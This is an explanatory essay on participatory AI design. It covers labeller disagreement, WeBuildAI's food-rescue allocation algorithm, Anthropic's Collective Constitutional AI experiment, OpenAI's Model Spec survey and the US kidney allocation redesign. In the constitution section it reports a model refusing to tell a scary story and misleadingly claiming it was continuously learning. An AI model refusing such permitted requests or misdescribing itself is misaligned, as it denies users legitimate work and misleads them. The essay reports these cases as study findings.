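Developers often hide disagreement between labellers by merging everyone's labels into one. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) criticises projects that recruit too few people with the most relevant perspectives and then publish only the merged labels. If three readers in ten see a threat in an officer's words, a majority vote records no threat. Keeping the individual labels lets later users see that the case is disputed. *Community informed AI models for police accountability*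 proposes tools that preserve more than one perspective, and illustrates the approach with body-camera footage of traffic stops. Not every disagreement should be preserved, however. A reader who labels the same complaint differently a week later has probably made a mistake, whereas a steady difference between groups more likely reflects how they understand the event.

Reliability means that readers apply the categories consistently, and the obvious way to measure it can flatter a project. Suppose two volunteers each mark 5 of the same 100 complaints as sexual violations, but only 2 of their choices overlap. They agree on those 2 and on the 92 that neither marked, so they agree 94% of the time. Most of this comes from the category being rare. If each had marked 5 complaints at random, the expected agreement would be 90.5% (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects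 for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.37 is low for labels that will train a classifier. A low kappa would be a reason to clarify the definitions or discuss the disputed cases, whether the readers were volunteers or professionals.

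The volunteers in Beneath the Surface seem to have contributed more than cheap labels. If each complaint had one reader, 4,000 complaints among 200 people is about 20 each over five months. At five minutes per complaint, one paid annotator could label them all in about 333 hours, or eight or nine working weeks. The weekly sessions make more sense as research, since the discussions showed the team what to investigate next. That benefit is real but hard to value in money, and it has to be weighed against the volunteers' unpaid time. *If deliberation is the answer, what is the question?* (2022) argues that public participation in science and technology costs more than it appears to, and that its advocates fail to meet a minimal burden of proof because researchers so rarely evaluate it.

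### Speech, news reports and Wikipedia edits

Communities sometimes hold data that developers can't easily get elsewhere. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language, so it asked speakers to record themselves reading sentences. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totaling 310 hours of speech matched to text. By 2024, Te Hiku's system transcribed te reo Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixed Māori and English with 82%, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku used.

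Te Hiku also kept control of the recordings, so its community could decide who used them. This may have encouraged people to contribute, but the recording campaign had no comparison group, such as a similar appeal by an outside company, to test that. The software itself can be compared with OpenAI's Whisper, a multilingual speech recognition model that can transcribe Māori and was built without Te Hiku. Testing both on the same new recordings would help users choose between them, but it would not isolate the effect of participation, because the systems also differ in design and amount of training data.

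In other projects, communities mainly contribute a definition. Activists in many countries search the news for feminicides, the killings of women and girls because of their gender, to build records that governments don't keep. In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, Suresh and colleagues (2022) designed datasets and classifiers with such groups to find relevant articles. Repeated rounds of labelling targeted the models' weaknesses and revisited which deaths count as feminicide. Some models focused on particular groups of women, because a model trained mainly on the most common kind of case can do well on average and still miss the cases an activist group exists to record.

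The score of a classifier trained with activists' definitions and labels depends on whose definition the test uses. If an activist group counts deaths in police custody and a standard dataset does not, a model that finds these deaths will score lower on the standard test but be more useful to the group. Training a general model on the same number of articles would show how much the classifier's narrower focus helps. This comparison would measure the effect of participation only if the general model's developers had worked without the activists' definitions and labels.

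*Wikibench* (Kuo et al., 2024) applies the same idea to testing alone. Wikipedia uses AI tools to flag damaging edits, but outsiders usually create the datasets for testing these tools. Wikibench lets Wikipedia's editors choose the edits, label them and discuss their disagreements. In a field study on the site, the resulting datasets captured where editors agreed, disagreed or were unsure. Participants also refined the label definitions and decided which edits belonged in the data.

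A test built from editors' labels gives the community a say in what counts as an error without requiring anyone to retrain a model. Developers could fairly easily score the same moderation model against the editors' labels and against outsiders' labels for the same edits. Any difference in the scores would come from the labels, and would show how far the usual test departs from the community's judgement. To find out whether moderation improves, developers would also need to use each set of labels to choose or adjust a model, and editors would then compare the results on new edits without knowing which model produced which. The field study shows that editors can build this kind of test, but it did not measure the effect on moderation.

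## Turning stakeholders' preferences into an allocation algorithm

When a service can't meet demand, people have to decide who should come first. No record can settle that question, whereas Wikipedia's editors can examine an edit when they argue about whether it did damage. One approach is to learn each person's priorities from their choices and combine the results into an algorithm. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known attempt, a project with the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue.

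The charity takes surplus food from donors such as grocery shops and sends it to recipient organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff called dispatchers choose the recipient, and volunteers drive the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the food. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce this workload and spread donations more evenly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so short drives for volunteers can mean less food for poorer neighbourhoods. Over a year, Lee and colleagues asked 23 participants how the algorithm should balance distance against need: 3 staff members, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors.

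### From one person's choices to a model

The researchers described each recipient by eight factors:

- travel time from the donor
- number of clients
- access to fresh food in the area
- household income in the area
- poverty rate in the area
- weeks since the last donation
- number of donations in the past three months
- type of food on offer

The researchers took the factors from earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders, keeping those that people mentioned most and that had reliable data. They left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have suggested clients' race, sex or age and led to prejudice.

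Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions. Each question showed two randomly generated recipients and asked which should get a donation. From the answers, the researchers estimated a utility function for each person:

μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + …

Here x is the list of a recipient's factors, βᵢ is the list of weights that person *i* puts on them, and μᵢ(x) is how much good that person thinks the donation would do there. In an invented example, a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A recipient with a poverty score of 0.5 and a travel score of 0.8 gets 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. A second recipient, with scores of 0.2 and 0.1, gets 0.3, so the model ranks it higher.

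People don't answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the model adds random noise from a normal distribution to each utility. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the volunteer would choose the higher-ranked recipient only 53% of the time, because 0.3 and 0.2 are so close. A gap of 1 would raise this to 76%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best account for the person's answers.

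Participants could also set the weights by hand, giving points to each factor. The 15 who completed every individual session compared their two models and chose one to represent them. Ten chose the fitted model and five the one they had written. Among the 14 with full results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new questions, and the handwritten models 78%. Guessing would get 50%. Some fits were poor, including one volunteer's fitted model at only 56%, partly because a straight line can't represent several participants' preference for medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. More flexible models did no better, probably because 50 or so answers are too few to train them.

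One participant from a recipient organisation chose a handwritten model that was right 76% of the time over a fitted one that was right 90% of the time, because they thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case reactions. Predictive accuracy is therefore an incomplete test of whether a model represents someone, since a person may want the algorithm to be more consistent than they are.

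### The Borda vote

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* recipients, the one in position *k* of a ranking earns *m* − *k* points, so with three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place none. The recipient with the most points across all the rankings wins.

All but one participant thought voting power should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46% of it, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The researchers split each group's share equally among its members, so each staff member had about 15% of the vote and each person from a recipient organisation had 3%.

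Suppose the choice is between a nearby pantry, a shelter that has had no food for weeks, and a distant soup kitchen in a very poor area. Suppose also that the members of each group agree with one another.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Shelter | Kitchen |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Kitchen | Shelter | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Kitchen | Pantry |
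| Donors | 11 | Kitchen | Shelter | Pantry |

The pantry gets 92 points (46 × 2), the shelter 119 (46 + 24 + 19 × 2 + 11) and the kitchen 89 (24 × 2 + 19 + 11 × 2). The shelter wins although it has the fewest first-choice votes, because nobody ranks it last. The Borda rule tends to favour such compromises, which suits a charity that depends on the goodwill of all four groups.

It also has the well-known weakness that the result can depend on which other options are on the list. In this example, the pantry finishes ahead of the kitchen, 92 to 89. If the shelter is closed that day, the kitchen beats the pantry by 54 votes to 46, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

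After the vote, the software shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher chooses which one gets the food. Most participants wanted a person to make the final decision, since staff know things that aren't in the database, such as which organisation makes peach pies.

### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those staff had made. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

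| | Staff decisions | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of recipients that got the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median of household incomes in recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm came much closer to an even spread than staff had. The shift towards poorer areas was smaller. The Gini index is also based on donations per organisation and doesn't account for how many people each one feeds, although participants' organisations served from 20 to 500 clients a month.

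Fairness and efficiency could both improve because the staff's decisions were far from the best available on either. According to Lee and colleagues, dispatchers often chose what was convenient and tended to remember organisations they had recently used. A busy dispatcher might send bread six miles to a pantry that always accepts, when a shelter five miles away in a poorer area has had nothing for weeks. Software that checks hundreds of recipients for every donation can find many such improvements. Once it has made them, sending more food to poor areas would mean longer drives, and the participants' disagreements about how to balance fairness and efficiency would matter more.

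The simulation probably overstates the algorithm's performance somewhat. It excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take the type of food on offer, but it didn't model recipients turning down donations or volunteers declining trips. Some of the staff's odd-looking choices may have been second attempts after a refusal.

A larger problem is that the baseline was the staff's own decisions. That suited the charity, which wanted to know whether the algorithm would improve on current practice. But the comparison can't show how participation affected performance, because an algorithm designed by experts might also have beaten the staff. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) developed a matching algorithm from the same charity's data, and it too made allocation much fairer than current practice. Better search could therefore account for most of WeBuildAI's gains. To separate the effect of participation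 from that of better search, researchers could run an expert's formula and the stakeholders' models on the same donations, with the same limits on opening hours and food types. If the expert's version delivered shorter drives and an equally fair distribution, the difference in miles would be the extra driving caused by participation. Nobody yet knows whether this difference exists, though participants might find the extra miles worthwhile if it does.

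The 23 participants are also a narrow group to write a city's food policy. They had volunteered, and all but one were white. Eight left before they could compare their models, but the final algorithm still used the models built from their early answers. Four of the six donors took part in only one individual session. Only staff of the recipient organisations represented the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients, who generally didn't know how the food reached them. That is a fair reason for not asking clients about volunteers' driving times, but a less convincing one for not asking them what food they need or which neighbourhoods go short.

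### What went into operation

No public account shows that 412 Food Rescue used votes from the 23 models to allocate live donations. Lee and colleagues named a field trial as their next step. A simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits did go into operation on Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that the charity and similar organisations use. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to research with Min Kyung Lee, WeBuildAI's lead author, and a colleague. The tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are close to the donor or have gone a long time without a donation, but dispatchers still make the decision. The platform's description doesn't mention voting or models of individual stakeholders.

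In WeBuildAI, the charity's staff had given the most weight to distance and time since the last donation. The other three groups had weighted most of the factors more equally, including poverty and access to food. One volunteer was troubled by how little weight the staff's models gave to need, and trusted the organisation less after seeing them. The operating tool thus seems closer to the staff's preferences than to the negotiated mixture, though this may not have been deliberate. Food Rescue Hero says it left out food insecurity figures because they are missing for some of the places its partners serve, and that it would like to add them.

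In *People Over Algorithms*, Hannah Ridge, a director at Food Rescue Hero, reports that deliveries have doubled since the tool's launch at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. This is encouraging, but sites with an unusually low count in one period tend to rise in the next without any help, and a growing platform would increase deliveries to many sites anyway. A comparison with similar cities that adopted the tool later would be more convincing. The charity is willing to use algorithms from academic research, since *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes another one there, for engaging volunteers. It may use a simpler ranking here because keeping personal models up to date takes effort as people come and go, though neither the researchers nor the platform gives this reason.

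### Objections to preference elicitation

Preference elicitation means asking people to choose between options and building a system from their answers. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), Robertson and Salehi argue against relying on it, using the example of San Francisco's school assignment system, which began in 2011. Families ranked any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned children to schools in a way that satisfied the rankings as efficiently as possible. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

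Families ranked options that someone else had already fixed. A council of African American parents wanted the district to create strong programmes in neglected neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good education. Families could not express that demand by ranking existing schools. WeBuildAI has the same limitation, because its participants could rank recipients but could not propose, say, that the charity buy a van for the areas volunteers avoid. They did have some influence over the criteria, since the eight factors came from interviews with stakeholders. Robertson and Salehi recommend asking people about a system's parameters, as WeBuildAI did, as well as about its outputs. But setting an algorithm's weights does not let participants decide whether to use an algorithm at all.

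A related complaint is that elicitation treats people's views as settled. San Francisco parents formed their views of schools from tours, scattered web pages and friends' opinions, and well-off white parents said their peers favored the same few schools. Views also change during elicitation. A researcher Delgado and colleagues interviewed about an AI system for allocating resources said many participants' priorities had changed greatly by the end. Someone might start out wanting resources nearby, then begin to think about poverty after comparing several cases. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) treats such instability as a problem for computational elicitation in general.

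The reply is that a good procedure helps people work out what they think. While writing rules, one WeBuildAI volunteer noticed that earlier answers had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided that size shouldn't matter, and answered new questions to retrain the model. This reply holds as long as different methods lead a person to the same preferences, and they don't always. One staff member's handwritten rules favoured poor areas, but their answers to paired questions favoured short drives, because the questions had made them think of real organisations and daily logistics. They chose the model fitted to those answers as more practical, but a project that used only one method would have recorded only one of these views and reported it as the participant's preference.

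The objection that votes replace deliberation is the hardest to answer. Robertson and Salehi point out that San Francisco's schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice, so satisfying each family could not achieve the district's goal for all of them. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, asked Food Rescue's participants what would do the most good, not what they wanted for themselves. Recipient organisations still had an interest in the answer, since a large pantry could have gained by giving extra weight to size. Lee and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to profit from such manipulation, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. One pantry with 3 votes in 100 would have had little effect, but several with the same interest would have had more.

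Seeing the models can also start a discussion. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models ranged from one dominated by travel time to one that gave recipients' needs equal weight. Staff also learned that they disagreed with one another about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. But the participants agreed on the basics. Every group favoured needier recipients and ranked distance among its top three factors. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) observes that few papers on preference elicitation deal with people whose values really conflict, and suggests that such systems may need channels for debate. Lee and colleagues likewise expect that polarised groups might need a public forum as well as a vote.

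Robertson and Salehi accept that preferences can build trust where people have roughly equal power and resources. This condition fits the people in WeBuildAI's sessions better than it fits the charity's clients, who were absent.

*From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) also questions the step from eliciting preferences to participatory design, and proposes ten dimensions for judging participation by people without technical training. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) summarizes the earlier paper's criticism: many projects collect preferences once and never build them into how a system decides or how people govern it. WeBuildAI does better on decisions, since it was designed to use every model for every donation. It is weaker on governance, because participants chose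 the voting weights but had no standing power to add a factor or suspend the algorithm. Lee and colleagues considered opening a later version to new members and updated models, which would have addressed part of the criticism.

### Calculated compromises and negotiated rules

Vineis and colleagues take the computational approach further. For each possible decision, their method predicts the outcomes and calculates how satisfied each party would be on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula then picks a compromise. Suppose these are the scores for a loan application:

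| | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant in full | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Grant a smaller loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Refuse | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A rule that protects whoever does worst (maximin) selects the smaller loan, because its lowest score is higher than the lowest score of either other option. A rule that multiplies the scores, the simplest form of Nash bargaining, selects the full loan. Both are reasonable definitions of a fair compromise, so somebody has to choose between them. Vineis and colleagues let the system's user choose by setting weights on measures such as accuracy, profit and equal treatment. The software then finds the rule with the best weighted total. Whoever sets the weights has a lot of power over the decision, and the method does not require that person to be someone the decision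 affects.

In tests on real lending data, models that only predicted repayment tended to be the most accurate but to treat groups less equally. The trade-off became sharper when Vineis and colleagues made the bank and the applicant more self-interested. Better predictive models and more training data did not clearly change how the compromises compared with the other strategies. These results give the sceptics some support, but the researchers show the size of the accuracy loss only in charts, and they invented the parties' preferences, using stereotypes with random noise added. Real applicants and regulators might want something closer to the accurate model, or further from it.

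AI FORA, an international research project on welfare services, relies much more on discussion. Ahrweiler and Gilbert (2026), in *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services*, describe its method, which grew out of case studies in nine countries. Researchers map how officials currently decide who gets a benefit and build a simulation in which applicants and social workers follow those rules. Social workers, policymakers, charities and others then play a game based on realistic stories about applicants, argue about the criteria and propose better rules. The researchers run the proposals through the simulation, which might show that a change creates a queue or shuts out a vulnerable group. They bring the results back to the players, who revise their proposals.

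Once the group has agreed on a set of rules, the researchers apply them to an artificial population that statistically resembles the real one and train a model to reproduce the decisions. Stakeholders review this prototype before any agency considers using it. The procedure addresses much of the criticism of preference elicitation, because people can invent options, change their minds and hear one another's reasons. To include people with little power, the project held "Safe Spaces" at Benedictine monasteries.

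Training on agreed rules also avoids copying past officials' biases, but the model's accuracy then measures only how well it reproduces those rules. A model could match the rules in 99% of artificial cases and still overlook people who can't document their income, if the rules overlook them. Finding out whether it is less accurate than a conventional model would require a test on real applicants, against an outcome that both sides accept as the right one to measure. The simulations can't replace that test. Martha Bicket, reflecting on the Spanish, Estonian and German cases in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's book, writes that the team did not design the simulations to predict real-world outcomes, and describes them as scaffolding for discussion.

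## Language models trained on rules written by the public

Public agencies rarely build the same system both with and without the affected community, so most cases lack a clean baseline. A developer of language models can create one fairly easily by training one copy of a model on its own rules and another on the public's, then giving both the same tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say that, to their knowledge, the result was the first language model tuned on principles gathered from the public.

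The experiment used Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and collects prompts. For each prompt, a grader model compares two possible answers and selects the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The developer uses these selections to train a second model to score answers, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. To train in different values, a developer can therefore start by changing the principles.

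### From votes to principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools could not match by race. To qualify, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, many participants submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about generative AI and discussing it, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI.

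The participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The team started with 21 statements and let each participant add more after casting 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but could not discuss the statements with one another.

Polis places people with similar voting records close together on a map and divides the map into groups. It found two groups here, one with about 65% of the participants and the other with 35%. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

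group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose that 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agree with one statement, and that 86% of both groups agree with another. Overall support is similar, at 83% and 86%, but the scores are 0.57 and 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. This rule lets either group block a statement, whereas the food charity's Borda vote picked a compromise between options.

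*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, treats the public model's results as a step towards more democratic training but objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if it votes differently enough for Polis to find it. People with disabilities, for example, might be spread across both groups and have no group of their own.

The formula also removes the hardest questions. It excluded a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation across the statements as a whole, which is encouraging, but most people can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind. The constitution gave no guidance on what to do when two principles conflict, so that was left to the model.

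The team selected statements from the highest score down until they contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. Merging and rewording these statements produced 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's 58. About half the concepts appeared in both lists. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. It had no close match for some of Anthropic's cautions, such as avoiding the appearance of medical authority.

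### How the two models compared

The researchers trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time. They used the same data, settings and random seeds for both, so only the constitution differed.

| Test | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
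| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance. The gap in mathematics is about five of the test's 1,319 problems. The helpfulness scores are also too close to separate. They use Elo, a rating system from chess, to turn people's choices between two models' answers into scores.

The result for harmlessness is less clear. The models' scores differ by 22 points, which means that raters would prefer the company model's answers about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap barely statistically significant, but Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post from October 2023, reported no significant difference. With 500 comparisons for each pair of models, chance could shift a 50% result by about four percentage points either way, so the evidence for a real gap is weak. The direction of the gap is also slightly uncertain,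 because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmfulness" in their table but "harmlessness" in their text. If the text is right and the gap is real, the public model did worse on harmlessness.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test consists of questions that can't be answered from the text provided, such as which of two applicants, one young and one old, is bad with computers. A biased model answers according to the stereotype. The public model had a lower bias score in all nine categories, which included age and race, and the difference was especially large for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the overall difference "clear but small".

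Luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain nine results in the same direction. However, the results are not independent, because the team compared only one finished model per constitution, and that model produced all nine scores. Training several models on each constitution with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. A model trained to be impartial may also say more often that it can't tell, which is the right answer to these questions but unhelpful when the text does contain the answer.

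A test of political opinions provides some evidence of this reluctance. The public model's answers matched those of Americans less well than the company model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The public had asked for a neutral chatbot, and Huang and colleagues think the match was worse because the public model more often declined to give an opinion.

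The models' answers to individual prompts show the effect of particular rules. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company model said it had no view. But the public's list also included "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model refused to tell a scary story about death. Another rule favoured answers that showed learning from mistakes, and the model told a user, misleadingly, that it was continuously learning. These examples show that a popular rule can make a chatbot worse in ways its supporters probably didn't intend, but not how often such answers occurred, because the researchers wrote some prompts specifically to bring out differences. Participants had voted on the rules without seeing examples of how a model might apply them.

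The experiment is good evidence against the claim that public rules must lower measured performance, but it is an undemanding test, because a constitution about honesty, manners and harm has little to do with arithmetic. The improvement in bias is also consistent with the sceptics' inequality, because Anthropic had not written its constitution to minimise bias on BBQ. An employee could have added a principle about disability without any public process, but nobody had. Claude Instant and these benchmarks are long out of date, and the results are little help in predicting how public rules would affect an AI agent that works on its own for hours.

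### Decisions the participants did not make

Participants influenced what the model should aim for, but the organisers made nearly every other decision. CIP alone moderated the statements, leaving only 275. It removed duplicates and nonsense, but also statements about what the product could do or who could use it, so participants could not vote on those subjects. One such statement was that people with a criminal record should have restricted access, and another was that the AI should report illegal activity. There was a technical reason to remove both, because changing a constitution could not have put either into effect.

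During training, an early version answered "hey" by apologising for its harmful previous responses, so the researchers gave harmlessness data less weight. Anthropic wrote that this weighting mattered much more than the team had expected. The team also trained both models on the same prompts and later said this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. This may have made the two models more alike than their constitutions were.

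The researchers also chose the tests, none of which directly measured whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that this question remained open. The researchers also did not show a new sample of the public unlabeled answers from both models and ask which they preferred, a simple check that would have suited the experiment's purpose.

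Participants had no vote on deployment. According to their instructions, the rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", but the public model remained an experiment and Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude. In its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. The exercise reaches placation at most on Arnstein's ladder.

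### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI tried a different method for its own rulebook, the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Participants judged examples instead of proposing rules. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Unlike Anthropic's participants, they could therefore see the behaviour they were being asked about.

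OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

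Researchers and an automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The automated process could handle far more comments but missed some subtleties, such as participants' wish for models to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, says the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules, which developers and users can't override.

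The reviewers had some good reasons not to follow the rankings automatically. For example, people who ranked persuasive political messages were not asked what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them. But OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to participants, who might have changed their minds after hearing about this risk or thought the company was exaggerating it. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and concedes that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. The survey also adds little evidence to the dispute about performance, because it compared people's rankings with a document and did not compare two models.

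### Public input in 2026

The leading developers now consult more people but still write the rules themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as the company's own vision of the model's values and behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, people outside the company and several Claude models contributed. The new constitution explains the reasoning behind it at length, whereas the 2023 version was a list of short instructions. Polis suited the list format because people could vote line by line, but writing a long, connected argument that way would be much harder.

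According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the company has also asked nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic says its research on users leads to changes in Claude's behaviour and products. The consultation was very large, but it included only users. It would miss a benefit claimant who has never used Claude but whose caseworker relies on it to summarise applications.

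OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, and admitted that its models do not yet fully follow the document. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users give instructions within them. Users can therefore change many defaults in their own conversations, but no one outside the company can change the firm limits.

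Some critics want to move these decisions out of the companies altogether. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that a handful of executives and officials are making high-stakes choices without political accountability. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. It would address how fast to develop the technology, a much larger question than those Anthropic and OpenAI put to their participants. Requiring companies to adopt the public's rules could be difficult in the United States. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of AI constitutions runs into the First Amendment's protection of speech.

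## Ten years of public negotiation over the US kidney allocation formula

The United States matches donated kidneys to patients using a scoring formula that includes statistical estimates of survival. Although the formula is not a modern learned model, its redesign from 2004 to 2014 is valuable evidence about participation, because the performance the negotiators gave up and the time they took are both measurable.

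The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, and a nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), has long run the matching system under a federal contract. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), 92,696 people were on the waiting list in July 2012, and surgeons performed about 11,000 deceased-donor kidney transplants a year.

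Under the old rules, a patient's priority depended mainly on time spent on the waiting list. A 75-year-old might receive the kidney of a 28-year-old and die a few years later with the kidney still working. A young patient might get a kidney from an old donor, outlive it and need another.

### From life-years to a compromise

In 2004, OPTN's board asked its kidney specialists to look into ranking patients by how much a transplant would help them. The specialists developed a measure called life years from transplant (LYFT), which is how long a patient is estimated to live with a particular kidney minus how long they are estimated to live on dialysis. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 years with the kidney and 20 on dialysis, and a 60-year-old would live 12 years with it and 7 on dialysis. The kidney would add 15 years to the younger patient's life and 5 to the older patient's, so the younger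 patient would get it.

OPTN presented this plan at a public forum in Dallas in February 2007. The Sun Journal (2007) reported a forecast that transplant patients would live a combined 11,457 extra years under the new rules. Mark Stegall, the surgeon who led the study group behind the plan, said that once this number had been presented, it was hard to argue against trying to achieve it. But the audience also saw a forecast that people in their twenties would receive 23% of transplants, up from 7%, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

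Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, was the first speaker that day without an MD or a PhD. He had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. Grawe argued that the plan would punish him for looking after himself so well that he didn't need a transplant until middle age. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

Some surgeons had similar doubts. Michael Abecassis of Northwestern University worried that people would trust the system less and donate fewer organs. J. Richard Thistlethwaite of the University of Chicago objected that the plan put length of life ahead of quality of life, and wanted a much fuller public debate.

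David Robinson, a researcher who later wrote a book about the redesign, said in a talk at Data & Society that the attempt to maximise life-years alone ended after this meeting. The committee still kept LYFT, and in OPTN/UNOS's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) it proposed combining LYFT with time on dialysis, because patients had asked for a way to gain priority as they waited. This version would have cut the share of kidneys going to people aged 50 and over from 50% to 38%. Hospitals complained that it was too complicated. Because a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, hospitals would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, which presented the view of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, Freeman, Matas and colleagues wrote that including LYFT "raised many questions".

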